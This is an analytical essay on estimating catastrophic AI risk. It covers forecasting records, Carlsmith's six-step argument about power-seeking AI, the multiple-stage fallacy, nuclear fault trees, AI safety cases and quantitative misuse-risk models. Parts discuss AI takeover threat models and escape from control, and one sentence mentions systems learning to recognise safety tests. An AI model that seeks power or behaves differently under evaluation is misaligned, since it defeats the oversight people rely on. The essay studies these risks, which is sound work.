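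The misses in Todd's review are less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Anyone who expected it to slow down would, because of that one mistake, have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and revenue.

The record therefore counts against the sceptics on the pace of AI progress. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, but AI has changed quickly. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated this pace, giving only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But someone who misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics could still be right that killing every human is extremely difficult, which test scores can't settle.

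*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, ends with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity, as Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* explains. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. That accuracy is a good reason to take its dates seriously, but it gives much less support to the ending, which depends on the goals such agents would have and whether people could stop them.

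### Language models as forecasters

Language models have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Chance could easily explain the latest difference, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

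The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably reached the level of skilled humans on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that such progress changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that models couldn't compete with the best humans. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

A larger group of models is not necessarily better. A team of all 274 AI forecasters on Metaculus scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the ten best AI forecasters alone. Adding weaker forecasters can make an average less accurate, just as a majority vote among models can do worse than the best model.

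Models could help with catastrophic risk by answering far more questions than people have time for, including the 1,024 combinations in the earlier example. However, Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

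The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the rest many times to see how much difference the decision made. The replays could also be used to score forecasts of rare disasters, because 10,000 replays would include about 100 occurrences of a 1% event. A good score would at least show that a model can tell 1% from 5% in the game, though the real world is harder to forecast.

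Both models and people have trouble forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Models that match human forecasters on elections can also make the same mistakes as humans about AI. Developers deciding about a release need the models' help most on this subject.

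### Whether to give a number at all

The table sets the recent personal estimates beside the medians from the 2023 study:

| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, if companies take no proactive steps | AI takeover | Three years | Near 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
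| Worried group | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |

Some critics think figures like these mean very little. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a software engineer's reply to Hubinger, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists estimating the dangers of COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks and knew a lot about the biology. Gold argues that Hubinger's 10% has no data or model behind it, yet the public will hear it as an expert measurement. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should explain how things could go wrong, but sees no need for a made-up probability. Security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see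 a familiar fight*, similarly argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight instead of panic.

Gold is right that the evidence can't support a precise figure. Hubinger couldn't use the record to defend 10% against someone who said 5%.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a company can remove a risk by delaying a release, and a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above

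1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

A company that releases the system anyway is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It is making this judgement even if it refuses to give a number, and refusing makes the judgement harder for others to challenge.

A rough number is sometimes enough. If the 2023 estimates applied to this release, delay would be the better choice under either the sceptics' 0.12% or the worried group's 20%. One of the sceptics similarly wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. But if a disaster were only 20 times as bad as the delay, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on which group was right. A single number from either group would then be of little help to the company, which would need to know how each group thinks the disaster would or wouldn't happen and how likely each step is.

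## Dividing a question about catastrophic risk into parts

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster long before AI developers did. In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so nobody could calculate its probability from past cases. The US government paid for a study that divided the disaster into smaller failures, such as stuck valves, for which some records existed. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the project, which took three years and cost $3 million.

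The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that serious accidents were very unlikely. Critics attacked its calculations so vigorously that the NRC appointed outside experts to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its results were.

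### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works backwards to everything that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards to its possible consequences. Both connect events through "and" and "or".

For example, if water flows through two open valves side by side, it stops only if both close by mistake, so the tree joins the two failures with "and". If the valves were one behind the other, either failure would stop the water, and the tree would use "or". If each valve fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that the water stops is 0.01% with "and" and 1.99% with "or".

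In an event tree, analysts multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the building then leaks one time in ten. This path would lead to one leak in a million years. A real reactor has billions of possible paths, so analysts have to choose which to follow.

Where the study lacked records, engineers guessed the probabilities of individual steps they knew well instead of guessing the probability of a core melt directly. Lewis and colleagues thought this reasonable, and pointed out that the odds experienced people set on horses match race results remarkably well over time. They worried more about steps nobody had experience with, such as the vessel that holds the reactor core bursting.

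Their harshest criticism concerned the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The study wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times, so if the failures were independent, the chance of all three was 10⁻¹². In a more pessimistic model, all the rods failed in 1% of the cases where one did, which gave 10⁻⁶. The study didn't know how closely the failures were linked, so it took the geometric mean:

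√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 500 times higher. Nothing about the rods justified choosing one average over the other. The reviewers also thought the lower figure was absurd. A single manufacturing fault or bad repair can affect every rod at once.

The reviewers preferred a calculation by NRC staff that hardly divided the problem at all. In 659 reactor-years of experience, one test had found a shutdown system that didn't work. With monthly tests, such a fault lasts two weeks on average before someone finds it, so the chance that the system is out of order when a reactor needs it is about

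1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

This was four to five times the study's estimate.

The study claimed that its final probabilities were correct to within a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues were sure this range was too narrow, but could not say by how much, or whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were not convinced by the study's dismissal of fires and earthquakes as minor causes. On the other hand, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise their way out of trouble, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study had underestimated the risk by less than a factor of four at worst, and had most likely overestimated it.

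The trees were more useful for comparing causes than for producing a total. They showed that a problem with one kind of valve contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and operators fixed the problem. This finding would have been just as useful even if every probability in the study had been ten times too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had presented the totals with too much confidence. The agency kept the method and now considers it one of its most powerful regulatory tools.

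### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Reactor engineers could at least test valves. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, had no failure rates at all and gave a personal probability for each step. The steps, all by 2070, are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that carry out plans, understand what power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy (65%).
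2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

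Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all six is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can change this result a lot. If the first five probabilities were ten points higher and the last were 99%, the product would be 12.5%. If all six were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. The first product is about eight times the second, though few people would consider the difference between 65% and 75% a serious disagreement about the future.

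Carlsmith found an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%, by using the lowest and highest figures he thought plausible. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it had risen to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures. Twelve gave overall probabilities, from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the questions to a group of superforecasters, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' figures with those of three reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the philosopher David Wallace, and an anonymous software engineer. The products are calculated from the figures above them.

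| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Very costly failures | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | not given | 70% | 40% |
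| Product of the steps | 5% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Own overall figure | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such AI by 2070, but thought costly failures almost certain if the first three steps all came true. The engineer expected such AI to be possible but did not expect the failures. If both learned that such AI was certain to arrive and changed none of their other estimates, Wallace's figure would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. If the reviewers had given only a total, readers could not have seen this difference, which matters because AI progress has since been much faster than most forecasters expected.

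The steps can also be read in different ways. The superforecasters gave the AI in step 1 an 80% chance, but in a separate question they gave artificial general intelligence by 2070 only 40%. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap. For step 6, the superforecasters gave 40%, less than half Carlsmith's own figure. He thought this step was largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record matters less.

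### Whether a long chain pushes the answer down

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half. The product of n steps then drifts towards

1 / 2ⁿ

whatever the question is about. This is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares's own estimate was about 77% with three steps, but only about 69% with six.

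*Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each at most a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was at most 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the prediction-market estimate was 75%.

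Silver's overall estimate may have been sensible in August, but his estimates for the later stages were probably wrong. Anyone who sees Trump pass four stages has learned that he is a stronger candidate than they thought, so they should expect him to pass the fifth. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

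A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies turn out to be careless about AI. If they are careless, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any step by itself will correctly give it 50%, and six of these multiply to 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is

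½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

After five steps have happened, the world is almost certainly the careless one, and the sixth has a 90% chance.

The superforecasters' answers are consistent with this bias, since their medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. The gap could also arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two steps. One says 90% and 20%, another says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, which gives a product of 4%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%.

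Carlsmith accepted that people may not fully account for the earlier steps, but replied that some events do require many things to happen. For example, multiplying is the right way to estimate the chance that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, just after they have won the lottery. A short argument can hide such conditions. He also rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

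Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions, when one could just as well make survival depend on one. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if not all three conditions held. Likewise, a catastrophe could happen even if one of his own six premises were false. For this reason, he called the product of their probabilities a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two.

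*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes to disaster can inflate a risk estimate, just as dividing one route into a chain of required steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes, each given a modest-sounding 10% chance, imply a 65% chance that at least one happens.

Long chains can therefore produce estimates that are too low, but there is little evidence that they always do. Silver's forecast became famous because it failed, and nobody has collected the chains that turned out well. It helps to ask for the total separately, as Good Judgment did, and look into any difference between the two estimates. It also helps to treat a shared cause, such as careless governments, as a separate question instead of leaving it hidden inside several steps. Carlsmith said he hoped to do more of this.

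### Missing branches and extra detail

Whoever draws a tree also influences the people who judge it. Fischhoff and colleagues found in *Fault trees* (1978) that people were quite insensitive to omissions from a tree. People also judged a branch to be more important when the researchers presented it as two. Adding detail to the tree as a whole had only small effects.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to call it more likely. Their experiments confirmed that spelling out a possibility raises its judged probability, and that spelling out the alternative lowers it.

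A worried analyst who lists eight ways an AI system could escape control will therefore tend to get a higher estimate than one who asks about escape in general. A sceptic can get a lower estimate by listing eight ways to catch the system, and both lists can be accurate. The effect isn't universal. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues observed some people whose probabilities for the parts added up to more than their probability for the whole, and others whose probabilities added up to less.

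Missing branches are harder to deal with than extra detail. An analyst can check whether the probabilities of the listed branches add up to more than 100%, but arithmetic can't reveal a branch that nobody thought of. The reactor reviewers wrote that a tree can never be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out is small. That is a reasonable aim for a reactor whose pipes all appear on a drawing, but it is much harder to achieve for an AI system whose developers are still discovering its abilities.

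Splitting can still make a numerical estimate more accurate when people know the parts better than the whole. Suppose a quantity is the product of three others, and estimates of each are typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of

2^√3 ≈ 3.3

This is much better than a direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. If all three errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. Splitting worked for valves because engineers had records of them. It helps less when every part is as obscure as the original question, as most of Carlsmith's parts were in 2021.

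### Safety cases

Developers deciding whether to release an AI system can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Like a claim tree, a safety case divides a main claim into subclaims, which different specialists may judge.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a case whose main claim is that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two subclaims are that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks easier in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Both are claims that the system lacks a dangerous ability. If a system had such an ability, its developer would have to argue instead that people can control the system or trust it not to use the ability.

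Confidence drains away quickly as the subclaims multiply. Suppose the main claim needs ten subclaims, and a different expert is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten subclaims are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each of ten subclaims has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold depends on how their failures overlap. At worst, no two fail together, so their 5% chances of failure add up and the chance that all ten hold is 50%. At best, they all fail together and the chance stays at 95%. Ten careful people can therefore each report that their part is almost certainly fine without anyone noticing that the whole argument may have only a 50% chance of holding.

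Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from the overall confidence required, using a small fragment of a safety case with seven components. To be 95% sure of the fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each component. They got this result both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts (7 × 0.7%). The two methods agree because independence hardly matters when each doubt is so small. They expect developers to find it very hard to reach such confidence, particularly in claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. If a decision required 99.9% confidence, each of the seven would need about 99.99%.

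A 40% chance that some subclaim is false can mean a smaller chance of disaster, because the system may be harmless even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake. If a flawed argument led to a disaster one time in 100, the risk from such flaws would be 0.4%. But the developer would have to defend the figure of one in 100, which the safety case did not cover.

Barrett and colleagues suggest ways to get more confidence from the same evidence. A developer could support one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim holds if any one of them is sound. This helps less if a single mistake can undermine them all, for instance if they all rely on tests that the system has learned to recognise. The developer could also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of damage above a certain sum is no more than a stated percentage. This is easier to defend than a claim of no risk,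 but someone must still decide whether that much risk is acceptable.

The team tried estimating the probability of each subclaim with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. Language models played all the experts. This makes the process repeatable and leaves a record of the reasoning, but models that share an error can agree on a wrong probability every time.

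They also recommend that people outside the company search for reasons to doubt the case. This is the most direct remedy for missing branches, because the outsiders' job is to find what the developer left out. Nobody has settled how much checking is enough. Standards for car and aircraft software prescribe more checking for more dangerous parts, but frontier AI has no such standard. Barrett's team concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult, though trying to do so can improve the safety case.

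### Risk models with a number for every step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a method closer to the reactor study's to AI. It divides a harmful scenario into parameters, such as how likely an attack is to succeed and how large a ransom the victim pays, and pairs each parameter with a measure of AI ability. Experts estimate the parameter's value at several levels of ability, so that a new model's test scores can be turned into a level of risk. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and follows a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence.

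The availability of experts limits this approach. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to estimate how much AI would help a criminal group create and deploy malicious software. Eleven agreed, and only seven answered every question. Starting from a 25% chance of success without AI, the experts thought that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, might add 5 to 10%. Newer models have long since overtaken those. Researchers can use the curve relating benchmark scores to risk to estimate the effect of a newer system without starting again, but the curve still depends on the judgement of about ten people.

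Language models can estimate many more parameters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models' estimates with those of human experts in a scenario about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

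If a risk model multiplies two such quantities and each is 70% too low, the estimated risk is only 9% of what it should be. The researchers acknowledge that the totals may be systematically too low. The models also sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less, when it should help them more. This mistake is easy to spot because the question is divided into parts, but someone who saw only the final risk would have missed it.

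Agreement between models and experts doesn't show that either is right, since nobody has yet compared these estimates with actual attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few people know both AI and the fields where it might do harm, and that consulting them formally is expensive. It describes models' estimates as coherent and plausible but unreliable in some respects. Forecasting tests such as ForecastBench could show how far to trust these estimates, but the tests don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

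Cybercrime happens often enough that researchers can eventually check many of these numbers. For an engineered pandemic, they would have few outcomes to check against, so the same method would depend more on the steps they can measure in advance.

### A subquestion that researchers measured

One such step is to establish whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. By 2025, the best language models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. These scores don't establish that the models could help beginners a lot, because written tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner would know what to ask or how to use the reply.

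Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

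This is much better evidence than a guess or a written test, and it should lower the estimate for that step. Its effect on the root question, whether AI will contribute to a biological catastrophe, is smaller. One reason is that a trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI helps. For example, if 10% of people succeeded without AI and 20% succeeded with it (both rates are invented), a trial with 153 people would detect even this doubling less than half the time.

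The result is also limited to models from the middle of 2025, and later ones are far more capable. Novices are only one group of concern. A trained biologist already has the practical skills but might need help with something else, such as planning. And an average over 153 people is weak evidence about the one person in 10,000 who is unusually able and persistent, and who may be the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

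No laboratory trial covers the remaining steps. Someone has to want to cause mass death, obtain the materials, avoid detection and release something that spreads, and health authorities have to fail to contain it. AI might affect each of these steps, and measuring its effect on one gives little information about its effect on the others. If AI had no effect on novices' laboratory skills but doubled the number of trained people who tried, the risk from trained people could still double.
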